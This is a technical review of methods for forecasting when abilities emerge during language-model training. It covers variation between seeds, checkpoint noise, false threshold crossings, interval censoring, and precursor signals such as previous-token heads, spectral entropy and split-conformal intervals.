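Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models get better at prediction but become less alike. For example, two runs might both give the correct word a probability of 1% at step 256, then give it 30% and 5% at step 2,000. Induction heads also start to form in this period, so the runs differ most sharply as abilities that depend on context begin to appear.

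Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions diverged most for rare words and for content words such as nouns. An ability that depends on rare words may therefore vary more between seeds than one that depends on basic grammar, but the study did not measure when abilities appeared.

Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rising learning rate at the start of training may have influenced the early phases. One of their five runs at 410 million parameters, seed 3, is also an outlier with loss spikes. They found a similar late pattern in MultiBERTs, an older set of repeated runs of the language model BERT. Those runs have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so nobody can check whether the early phases occurred there.

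### Seed checks in pretraining and fine-tuning

Two 2026 studies of pre-pretraining included repeated runs. Pre-pretraining means training a model briefly on artificial sequences before training it on ordinary text. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, used sequences of matching brackets and measured how many tokens sooner a pre-pretrained model reached the same loss as an ordinary one.

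Their smallest models had 154 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They tested 48 combinations of natural language, tokenizer and bracket sequence, with three seeds for each. Pre-pretraining helped with every seed in 20 combinations and hurt with every seed in six. In the other 22, it sped up training with some seeds and slowed it down with others. If pre-pretraining had been equally likely to help or hurt in each run, about 36 combinations would have given mixed results. It seems to help on average, but someone who trained with only one seed could easily conclude the opposite.

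Seeds can differ greatly in timing even when their losses hardly differ. Late in training, for example, the loss might fall by 0.01 over 30 million tokens. A difference of 0.02 between seeds would then correspond to 60 million tokens, or 9% of the 655 million tokens in these runs. Small differences in score can also produce large differences in timing for any ability whose score rises slowly near the threshold.

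Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained three ordinary models with 3 billion parameters, and their average scores varied little. The models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on ten benchmarks, and scored between 79.7% and 81.3% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Scores varied more on the part of BLiMP about words such as "any" and "ever", from 58.5% to 66.5%.

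This stability may be due to something other than model size. Both studies trained for 10,000 steps, but Yamaguchi and colleagues used batches with 32 times as many tokens, which makes each step less noisy. They also compared benchmark scores at similar points in training, whereas Riazhskykh and colleagues compared the time taken to reach a given loss. No onset times are available for individual abilities in the larger models, even though the researchers tested these models every 1,000 steps.

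The seed can still matter in fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same trained model. In the company preprint *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

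All three runs learned to reason in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was similar, between 132 and 152 words. The seed had little effect on the behaviour the training was meant to produce, but a large effect on whether the model followed the answer format. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they retrained smaller Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. Three runs are too few to show how often a run follows the format poorly.

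### Repeated reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning, a language model samples answers at random, and training makes the answers that earn more reward more likely. The random sampling adds another source of variation between runs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report when a behaviour emerged in each of several repeated runs, although a little-noticed appendix may contain such results.

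The closest case is *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which plots accuracy separately for three seeds under three kinds of reward. When only exactly correct answers were rewarded, one seed improved late in a 310-step run. The runs with the other two seeds had ended at steps 180 and 230, so they are right-censored for this late rise and might also have improved with more training.

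Other studies repeat the training but compare only the finished models. *Why2Speak* (2026) used three seeds for each of two rewards and found that the differences between runs were larger than the difference between the rewards. For the reward based on accuracy, one measure of behaviour differed in sign between seeds, with values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

Models with similar final scores can also improve at very different times in training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds finished within 2.1 points of each other on every benchmark except one, where they differed by 4.0. But after one pass through the training data, models trained with different recipes scored from 7.3 to 73.2 on a programming test, mainly because some had learned the answer format sooner. By the fifth pass, their programming scores were similar. This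 comparison doesn't separate the effects of the recipe and the seed.

Reinforcement learning already has a suitable method for measuring onset. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of general learning methods, used 30 seeds for every combination of method and environment and defined a "learning start" that separates the initial period from later improvement. A similar analysis of language models would need frequent tests and runs that continue well past the typical onset.

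### The lack of repeated runs at frontier scale

Earlier public collections had few sizes or few checkpoints. MultiBERTs has 25 finished models of one size, but only five of the runs have intermediate checkpoints, with 28 checkpoints per run. A set of ten GPT-2 runs from 2021 has 600 checkpoints per run but covers only two sizes, 124 million and 355 million parameters. PolyPythias added more sizes, but its largest models are not much larger than those in the earlier collections. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, but had not released the checkpoints when PolyPythias appeared.

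No public set of repeated pretraining runs appears to exist near the scale of today's frontier models. Each of the largest PolyPythias runs took about 7 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. GPT-3 models needed nearly 30 times as many before they could do the short arithmetic problems in Wei and colleagues' chart.

Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, which explains much of the gap. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 GPU-hours to train one 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, so ten seeds would take more than 11,000. Anyone forecasting a more advanced ability has to estimate the variation between seeds from much smaller models and simpler tasks, such as copying a string.

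## Movement from one checkpoint to the next

A laboratory that can afford only one large run cannot measure how much scores vary between seeds, but it can save many checkpoints and see how much the score moves between them. This movement can push a score over a threshold before the model has the ability. Some researchers also use the size of the movement as a guide to the variation between seeds, since this requires no extra training runs.

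Scores still fluctuate late in training, even in fairly large models. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. Scores rose in the long run but went up and down between neighbouring checkpoints on every category of task except translation, and larger models were not reliably steadier. Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, the largest model's multiple-choice score averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

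### Four sources of error

Four sources of chance affect a measured score, and they affect the onset time differently:

| Source | What chance decides | Effect on the measured onset |
|---|---|---|
| Finite test set | Which questions the test contains | Shifts all runs in roughly the same direction |
| Last training steps | The exact weights at the moment of saving | Makes single readings too high or too low |
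| Data order | When the run reads each text | Shifts or reshapes the run's whole curve |
| Starting weights | Where training begins | Shifts or reshapes the run's whole curve |

The test set does not change during a run, so it cannot make scores move by itself. But a small test makes small changes in the weights look large, because each question is worth more. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a quick test with 19 items, each worth about five percentage points. In the two reinforcement-learning runs that produced the released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 out of 19 across checkpoints.

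If a model samples its answers at random, testing the same checkpoint twice can also give two different scores. Repeated sampling reduces this measurement error without further training.

### Ten repeated runs with 7 billion parameters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. At each of 21 checkpoints, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores. They then averaged the 21 standard deviations to get the seed spread.

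They compared this spread with the uncertainty from the finite test set. For a score p on N questions, the 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

They also measured how steadily each score rose, using Kendall's rank correlation between score and training time. This compares every pair of checkpoints from a run, and is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and 0 if it does so half the time. The last column below converts the correlation into the approximate share of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher.

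| Benchmark | Questions | 95% interval (points) | Seed spread (points) | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 10,042 | ±0.9 | 0.2 | Over 99% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | ±2.7 | 0.8 | 94% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 1,319 | ±0.9 | 0.4 | 87% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | ±4.0 | 1.1 | 90% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | ±8.3 | 2.2 | 78% |
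| MMLU, answering with a letter | 14,042 | ±0.7 | 0.6 | 55% |
| MMLU, rating each answer's text | 14,042 | ±0.8 | 0.2 | 98% |

The interval is wider than the seed spread because all ten runs answer the same questions, so an unusually easy test raises every score. The seed spread is the right figure for a forecast about a particular test, but a forecast about the underlying ability also has to account for the interval. If a score near the threshold climbs one point every 1,000 steps, a four-point error in the test moves the onset by 4,000 steps.

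The two MMLU rows show how much a test's format can affect onset. At 210 billion tokens, the models still scored near chance when they had to answer with a letter, but scored 37.5% when Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its score in the letter format jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its score in the full-text format.

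Discarding the letter format as too noisy would have hidden that jump. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a study of a small Hindi language model, kept only benchmarks whose scores rose reliably with training. This is sensible for comparing models, but it favours abilities that improve gradually, and a forecaster may care most about the ones that stay flat and then jump.

### Using checkpoint noise in place of seed noise

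Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked whether movement within one run can replace expensive repeated runs. They trained 20 models with about a billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and defined three measures:

- Seed noise: average each run's score over its last n checkpoints, then take the standard deviation of these averages across runs with different starting weights.
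- Data-order noise: make the same calculation for runs that read the data in different orders.
- Checkpoint noise: take the standard deviation of the scores at the last n checkpoints of a single run.

The noise is usually divided by the average score to make benchmarks comparable. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with seed noise (R² = 0.82) and data-order noise (R² = 0.86). It correlated even more strongly with the average movement between checkpoints over the whole run, once the overall improvement was subtracted (R² = 0.95).

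These correlations support using checkpoint noise to rank benchmarks from steady to noisy. They don't show that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equal in size. If seed noise were always a third of checkpoint noise, the correlation would be perfect, but using checkpoint noise as an estimate of seed noise would give a value three times too large. The correlations also don't cover onset times, because all the seed comparisons use scores from the end of training.

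Scores may also vary less between checkpoints at the end of training, because the learning rate is usually low by then. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports on a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints gave better scores than single checkpoints for most of training, but the gap narrowed substantially as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. If the gap is partly due to noise in single checkpoints, noise measured at the end of training understates the noise around the time a capability appeared earlier in the run.

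Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in the OLMo 2 models over the last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart. The table gives it as a percentage of the average score:

| Benchmark | 1.5B model | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
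| MBPP (short programs) | 25.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| GSM Symbolic P2 (harder word problems) | 22.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Minerva MATH 500 (competition problems) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

Mathematics and programming scores are the noisiest relative to their average, especially in small models, partly because small models score so low on them. A movement of half a percentage point is 25% of a score of 2% but only 1% of a score of 50%. If a threshold is in percentage points, a forecaster should multiply the relative noise by the average score to convert it to the same unit.

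Using more questions does not always reduce checkpoint noise. AutoBencher, a set of over 30,000 machine-written questions, had more noise than a sample of 300 questions from an easier science test. Much of the movement in AutoBencher scores must come from changes in the model that affect many questions at once. Measuring the probability of the correct answer on a continuous scale helped far more. On Minerva MATH, this raised the ratio of the spread between models to the checkpoint noise from 1.9 to 88.6. But it also changes the event criterion, so it is better suited to tracking progress before the onset than to dating it.

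### Splitting the variance into parts

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, developed a way to separate the sources of variance without counting any of them twice. They pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times. For each question, they record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average error on a question is then:

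bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance + checkpoint variance

The bias is the share of wrong answers across all seeds and checkpoints. Suppose a question has a 50% success rate overall. If half the pretrained models always get it right and the others never do, all the variance comes from pretraining. If every model switches between right and wrong at successive checkpoints, all of it is checkpoint variance.

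A simple calculation overstates the earlier parts because each average still contains some noise from the later ones, so the method estimates that noise and subtracts it. For example, suppose the average scores of ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, each average covers 20 checkpoints, and independent checkpoint errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The leftover variance is 1.5²/20, or 0.11. Subtracting this from 0.5² leaves 0.14, so the true spread between seeds is about 0.37 points. Heineman and colleagues did not apply this correction to their seed noise. Madaan and colleagues did not average neighbouring checkpoints, so their seed spread contains the full checkpoint noise.

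In their main results, Zhong and colleagues split the variance only between pretraining and fine-tuning. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning variance was about twice the pretraining variance in the smallest model and six times in the largest. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model typically disagreed on about 8% of the questions, although overall accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

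This method used checkpoints from the last quarter of fine-tuning. It treats them as independent draws from one distribution, so applying it to pretraining requires care. If the score is still rising, the method counts real improvement as checkpoint variance.

### False crossings and late detection

Suppose a model's true score stays 3 points below the threshold, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A reading crosses the threshold by chance if its error exceeds two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. Over 30 checkpoints, the probability of at least one false crossing is

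1 − (1 − 0.023)^30 ≈ 50%

Requiring two crossings in a row reduces this to about 1.5%. The cost is a longer wait once the ability is real. The table gives the average number of checkpoints needed to meet each rule after the true score has jumped to the threshold or above it:

| Rule | False crossing in 30 checkpoints | Wait at the threshold | Wait 1.5 points above | Wait 3 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
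| One crossing | 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Two in a row | 1.5% | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Three in a row | 0.03% | 14.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

After a large jump, requiring a second crossing delays detection by only one checkpoint. A slow rise is harder to date. If the true score climbs half a point per checkpoint, the first crossing comes on average 1.5 checkpoints before the true score reaches the threshold, because there are many chances for an earlier reading to land above it by luck. The second of two consecutive crossings comes on average 1.7 checkpoints after the true score reaches the threshold. Dating the onset in the record to the first reading of the pair reduces the average error to 0.7 checkpoints, but a live alarm has to wait for both readings.

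Errors often persist from one checkpoint to the next, which makes the rule of requiring two crossings in a row less effective. Suppose each error lasts for three checkpoints, so that 30 checkpoints contain only ten independent errors. The chance of a false crossing falls from 50% to 21%. But each false crossing now lasts for three checkpoints, so requiring two in a row leaves the chance at 21%, compared with 1.5% when every checkpoint's error is independent. Requiring four in a row, which spans at least two independent errors, reduces it to about 0.5%.

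If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, a false crossing is followed by another about 18% of the time, compared with 2.3% if errors are independent. A forecaster should therefore use a flat part of the curve to estimate how long errors last before choosing how many crossings to require. In the Copilot runs, scores of 18 or 19 came in unbroken stretches, which could reflect a real improvement or a persistent error.

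Averaging several checkpoints is an alternative to requiring repeated crossings. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without pre-pretraining for 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. On BLiMP, six of the 12 differences changed sign when they replaced the last checkpoint with an average over the second half of training. One apparent gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3. The differences in average score on other benchmarks never changed sign.

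In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of recent checkpoints and tested the resulting model. If the noise in each checkpoint's weights is independent, averaging N checkpoints divides its variance by N. Averaging four checkpoints raised the rank correlation between score and training time from 0.24 to 0.75 on a reading test, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on GSM8K, and lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU. When the score is rising steadily, a four-checkpoint average also lags about 1.5 checkpoints behind the current model.

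To reduce noise from random sampling, Wang and colleagues count a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. This can move the onset much earlier. A model that solves a problem in 5% of single attempts has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts, so it would pass a 50% threshold on this measure.

### Onset times between sparse checkpoints

Even without noise, a checkpoint series can only place the onset between the last checkpoint that fails the event criterion and the first that meets it. Statisticians call this interval censoring.

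Replacing each range with its midpoint can hide differences between seeds, as with Pythia's early checkpoints, but it can also exaggerate them. Suppose checkpoints are 10 billion tokens apart, as in the runs by Madaan and colleagues, and onset times have a standard deviation of 2 billion tokens. If the average onset is 65 billion tokens, nearly every onset falls between the checkpoints at 60 and 70 billion. These runs all get the same midpoint, so the measured spread is almost zero. If the average is 70 billion, half the runs get a midpoint of 65 billion and half get 75 billion. The measured standard deviation is then about 5 billion, and the runs seem to form two clusters.

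A better method fits a distribution directly to the ranges. If F(t) is the probability that the onset comes at or before time t, each run contributes one of these probabilities:

- F(b) − F(a), if the ability appeared between checkpoints a and b
- 1 − F(c), if it had not appeared by the end of the run at c

The fitted distribution maximizes the product of these probabilities. This uses all the runs, including the right-censored ones, without assuming exact onset times. But if the onset falls in the same gap in every run, no method can recover the spread within that gap. The researchers then have to restart training from the checkpoint before the gap and save more often. A restart on different hardware may not reproduce the original run exactly.

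Noise can cause a false crossing of the threshold, which puts the onset in the wrong range. Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss an ability that appears and disappears between two of them.

### First appearance and lasting presence

Some abilities fade after they appear, as induction does in Pythia-70M. Answers to individual questions are even less stable. In the largest model Nishida and colleagues trained, many answers kept switching between right and wrong long after the early part of training. An onset measured on one question may therefore be only the first of many changes.

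A forecast can be about whether an ability appears at any point in training or whether the finished model has it, and the two probabilities can differ widely. If 16 of 20 runs meet the criterion at some point but only 12 still meet it at the end, the first probability is 80% and the second is 60%.

Whether to forecast an ability's first appearance or its presence at the end of training depends on how people will use the forecast. First appearance matters more for warnings about a dangerous ability, because someone could use or copy an intermediate checkpoint, while decisions about the finished model depend more on presence at the end. Nobody can date lasting presence until the run is over, so first appearance, confirmed by repeated crossings of the threshold, is the better default for forecasting timing. The forecast can then include a separate probability that the ability lasts until the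 final checkpoint.

A definition of lasting presence also has to allow for noise. If the true score stays 3 points above the threshold, with the same independent errors as before, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next 30 readings falls below it, so a rule that allows no dips would often date the ability far too late. Requiring at least nine of the next ten readings to be above the threshold would correctly confirm the ability about 98% of the time.

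## Forecasting onset inside a run from early signals

Researchers can also use a run's checkpoints to look inside the model while its score is still flat. Sometimes a precursor has already started to form. A precursor is an internal change that the capability needs and that forms before it. If a precursor forms early enough, it can trigger an alarm. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the onset.

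### Progress behind a flat score

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested whether a long plateau is a blind search that ends by luck. They used the light-bulb puzzle, in which a network must work out which few switches control a bulb. In a blind search, every step has the same chance of success, so a few runs should succeed almost immediately. If the median run took 10,000 steps, about 7% of runs would succeed within the first 1,000. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights also succeeded at similar times when trained on different data, so the timing on this task depended mostly on the starting weights.

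They explained the plateau with an idealised network that multiplies several signals together. With three relevant switches, the output depends on the product of three weights. If all three have the same size w, each grows at the rate w², as in Rawal and DeWeese's theory for three small layers. Starting from w = 0.01 gives:

| Time | Weight w | Product of the three weights | Time left until w = 1 |
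|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 99 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 49 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining time is exactly 1/w − 1, so someone who can measure w can calculate it at any point, while someone who sees only the output learns almost nothing for the first 90% of the wait. In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which weights matter, so Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose gradually while the error stayed flat, but they did not use it to forecast when a run would succeed.

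*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 once it has grokked. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at five frequencies, each of which sets how fast the angle turns as the number increases.

This gave them two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the model's error when its output keeps only the parts at those five frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training data without those parts. Together they divide training into three phases:

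| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general solution took shape over about 8,000 steps in which the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The two progress measures depend on the five frequencies found in the finished network, so nobody could have calculated them during the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

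Another measure from Nanda and colleagues tracks how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, and it can be computed without knowing which five the network ends up using. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. They acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the transition would come.

### Early signals of grokking

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a signal in the training loss, which is available in every run. They measured how strongly the loss oscillated around its slow trend during the first 400 steps. Across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, recipes with strong early oscillations tended to generalise by step 10,000.

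Oscillations are a signal of whether a network will grok, but they don't predict when. The evidence is that two charts look similar, with no count of wrong predictions. It also comes from comparing different training recipes, so it does not show that oscillations can distinguish seeds that grok from seeds that don't within the same recipe.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, did try to predict the timing. They measured how evenly a network's internal activity varies across its d = 128 dimensions. If p_k is the share of the variance along direction k, the normalised spectral entropy is

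H = −Σ p_k · ln(p_k) / ln(d)

H equals 1 when every direction has the same share and 0 when one direction has all of it. In the reported runs, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.61 when the network grokked, which is equivalent to an even spread over 44 directions shrinking to one over 19.

In all ten runs, entropy fell rapidly before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. The 95% interval for the share of runs that behave this way starts at 69%, because at that rate, ten out of ten would occur 2.5% of the time. On a second task, composing permutations of five objects, the detector registered the fall before grokking in only five of ten runs. The researchers attribute the misses to a detection window that was too long for such fast runs.

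The threshold of 0.61 gives less warning than the rapid fall. It is the average entropy at grokking, so a typical run crosses it only as it groks. One run grokked at an entropy of 0.654, so it had probably not crossed the threshold yet.

To forecast the onset, Truong and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

remaining steps = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, the formula gives about 4,700 steps until onset. It explains 54% of the variance in remaining time (R² = 0.543), and the 95% interval for a single run is about ±6,000 steps, which ranges from immediate onset to onset about 10,700 steps later.

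This improves only modestly on using no signal. The reported uncertainty in the average onset implies that onset times have a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps, so a forecaster who always predicted the average of 14,360 steps would need an interval of about ±8,000. Truong and colleagues compared the entropy formula with six other predictors, but not with always predicting the average.

The reported accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. The 3% to 4% error is for a forecast made one step before grokking, when a rule that always predicted grokking at the next step would be almost exactly right. The reported lead time of about 12,000 steps is measured from when the forecast error first fell below 20%, which nobody can identify until the run has grokked.

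They also tested whether the fall in entropy matters for grokking. When they mixed 10% of another example's internal activity into each example's, entropy fell more slowly and grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average. This is some evidence that grokking depends on the fall in entropy, but the mixing also blurs the information the network learns from, which could itself slow learning. In a simpler kind of network without attention, entropy fell but grokking never followed, so a forecast based on entropy alone would have been a false alarm.

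### Lead times and false alarms

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) argues that researchers have proposed many warning signs without scoring them as forecasts. For example, Howe says that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warning signals for four kinds of transition, including one modelled on heat capacity in physics, but reported no lead times, false-alarm rates or calibrated intervals.

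A false alarm is an alarm in a run that never acquires the ability. To measure how often this happens, a researcher needs negative runs, and Howe distinguishes three kinds:

- Right-censored runs, which might have acquired the ability with more training.
- Runs that settled on the wrong internal structure.
- Runs that the researcher deliberately built so that the ability could not form.

An alarm in a right-censored run may be correct, so counting it as false would penalise a good forecaster.

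Howe first tested alarms on 466 grokking runs. On new seeds, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the grokking delay. It failed when Howe changed the training to hold the overall size of the weights fixed. This change disrupted the measurements that had suppressed false alarms under ordinary training.

Another probe, which needed no knowledge of the correct answers, gave a lead of 34,200 steps in its first validation. But it raised false alarms on new negative runs in a confirmation test, and Howe concluded that it had mostly detected the changes to the training. The probe was a spectral measure, which is a reason to doubt similar signals until someone has tested them on negative runs.

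### Thirty runs of one recipe

For language models, Howe chose the induction head because researchers already know one of its precursors. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how previous-token heads form in early layers, and induction heads then form in later layers and build on them. In the simplified theory of Muşat and colleagues, however, attention to the preceding item forms last, so experiments have to establish whether the previous-token head gives any warning of the induction head.

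Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same recipe and different seeds. The training text was an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it, and passages sometimes repeated at varying distances. Howe counted the copying ability as present once the copy advantage reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. The copy advantage measures how much better the model predicts the repeated part of a random sequence, and an advantage of 2 nats means the model gives the right token about seven times the probability.

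All 30 runs acquired the ability, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The law of Aoyama and colleagues gives a single onset for all of them, because it depends only on the recipe. Howe's alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score, a measure of attention to the preceding token, reached 0.10. The table compares it with two other signals:

| Signal | Rank correlation with onset | Median lead (steps) |
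|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 |
| Slight early improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

Howe chose the loss threshold in hindsight to make the loss rule perform as well as possible. The rule ranked the seeds from early to late as well as the precursor did, but the ability was already appearing by the time the loss reached the threshold. In at least one run, the loss alarm came 25 steps after onset. A high rank correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, since an alarm that always sounded one step after onset would have a correlation of 1.

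The tie with the loss rule also leaves open why the precursor predicts onset so well. A late previous-token head may delay the induction head, or some seeds may learn everything more slowly. Either explanation would support a forecast for this recipe, but the difference matters if someone changes the training in a way that affects the two heads separately.

The experiment is a promising first result, but it comes from a single preprint by one author that has not been peer reviewed and covers one ability in very small models. The spread of onset times was also modest. The slowest onset was 1.31 times the fastest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had required.

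Before collecting the data, Howe pre-registered the predictions and pass marks in the project's own public code repository rather than with a third party. The paper reports many failed predictions, which makes selective reporting less likely. All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, so another group could check the main result cheaply.

### Split-conformal intervals

To turn an alarm into a forecast, Howe added 975 steps to the alarm time and put an interval around the result with a method called split-conformal prediction. The method uses past errors to set the width and does not assume that they follow a bell curve. It has four steps:

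1. Divide the completed runs into a calibration group and a test group.
2. Forecast the onset of each calibration run and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the n errors and take the one at position (n + 1) × 90%, rounded up.
4. Extend every new forecast by that amount in both directions.

With 15 calibration runs, the position is 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, which rounds up to 15. The interval therefore extends as far as the largest of the 15 errors. Howe's intervals were 300 steps wide, so the largest error was 150 steps. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a central forecast of 6,475 and an interval from 6,325 to 6,625.

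The method works because the error for a new run from the same recipe is equally likely to have any rank among the 16 errors. It is the largest only one time in 16, so the interval covers the onset about 94% of the time, averaged over possible calibration groups. One in 20 groups of 15 runs would produce intervals whose true coverage is below 82%.

Howe's intervals covered the onset in all 15 test runs, a result compatible with true coverage as low as 78%. They were much narrower than the full 1,750-step range of onsets. But someone who knew only that range could have made a forecast before training began, whereas forecasting from the precursor was possible only after about 85% of the time to onset had passed.

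### Runs in which the ability could not form

Howe then did 15 negative runs. Ten used the same language with no repeated passages, so learning to copy could not improve the model's predictions. The other five used one-layer transformers, which cannot form an induction head in this setting. The precursor alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but in this language the current token contains everything useful for predicting the next one, so attending to the previous token only helps with copying.

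Howe then designed a harder test, a "trap" language in which the odds of the next token also depend on the previous token, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. In ten runs where copying could not form, the head still formed and the alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. The false-alarm rate was therefore 100% in this language, compared with 0% in the earlier one.

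Ordinary text is more like the trap language than the first language. After "New York", for example, a model can predict the next word better if it knows that "New" came before "York". An alarm based only on previous-token heads could therefore easily go off too soon in a real language model, or go off in one that would never learn to copy.

The fix was to raise the alarm only when the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying appeared at the same evaluation. The improvement in copying was not reliable alone, because it appeared briefly and too early in two of the ten successful trap runs. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in either language. Across the ten successful trap runs, the order of the alarms matched the order of onset exactly, and the median lead was 1,900 steps.

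This perfect ranking is somewhat puzzling. A combined alarm goes off only once both of its signs have appeared. In the trap language the previous-token head forms early, so the alarm's timing probably depends on the improvement in copying. But in the first language, that same improvement had no relation to the onset time. Howe does not explain the difference, and ten runs are too few to show that it would recur.

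Howe calls the combined alarm's false-alarm rate "certified", but no false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Across all 33 negative runs in the study, the upper limit is about 11%, but these include several kinds of run that may not be equally difficult.

The exact false-alarm rate matters most for rare abilities. Suppose one run in ten acquires an ability, and the alarm sounds in every run that does. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, 100 runs would produce ten correct alarms and nine false ones, so an alarm would be right about half the time. With a rate of 1%, it would be right about 92% of the time. Ten runs with neither the ability nor an alarm are too few to tell the two rates apart, because a 10% rate would produce no false alarms in ten such runs about a third of the time.

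### Blind tests on new recipes

The split-conformal guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same recipe as the calibration runs. To see whether the rule would work elsewhere, Howe fixed it in advance and applied it once to new runs. In the first two tests, the forecast was that onset would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The third test used a different rule, described below.

| What changed | Onsets inside the interval | Median lead (steps) |
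|---|---|---|
| A wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 |
| A new artificial language of the first kind | 9 of 10 | 987.5 |
| A new learning rate, with the replacement rule | 5 of 5 | Not reported |

The first two results are good, but they depended on which settings Howe changed. Those tests left the overall pace of training almost unchanged, so the fixed offset still worked. When Howe halved the learning rate in a separate experiment, the gap between alarm and onset became 2.27 times as long, roughly 2,200 steps. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. An interval that ends 1,125 steps after the alarm would miss nearly all such runs.

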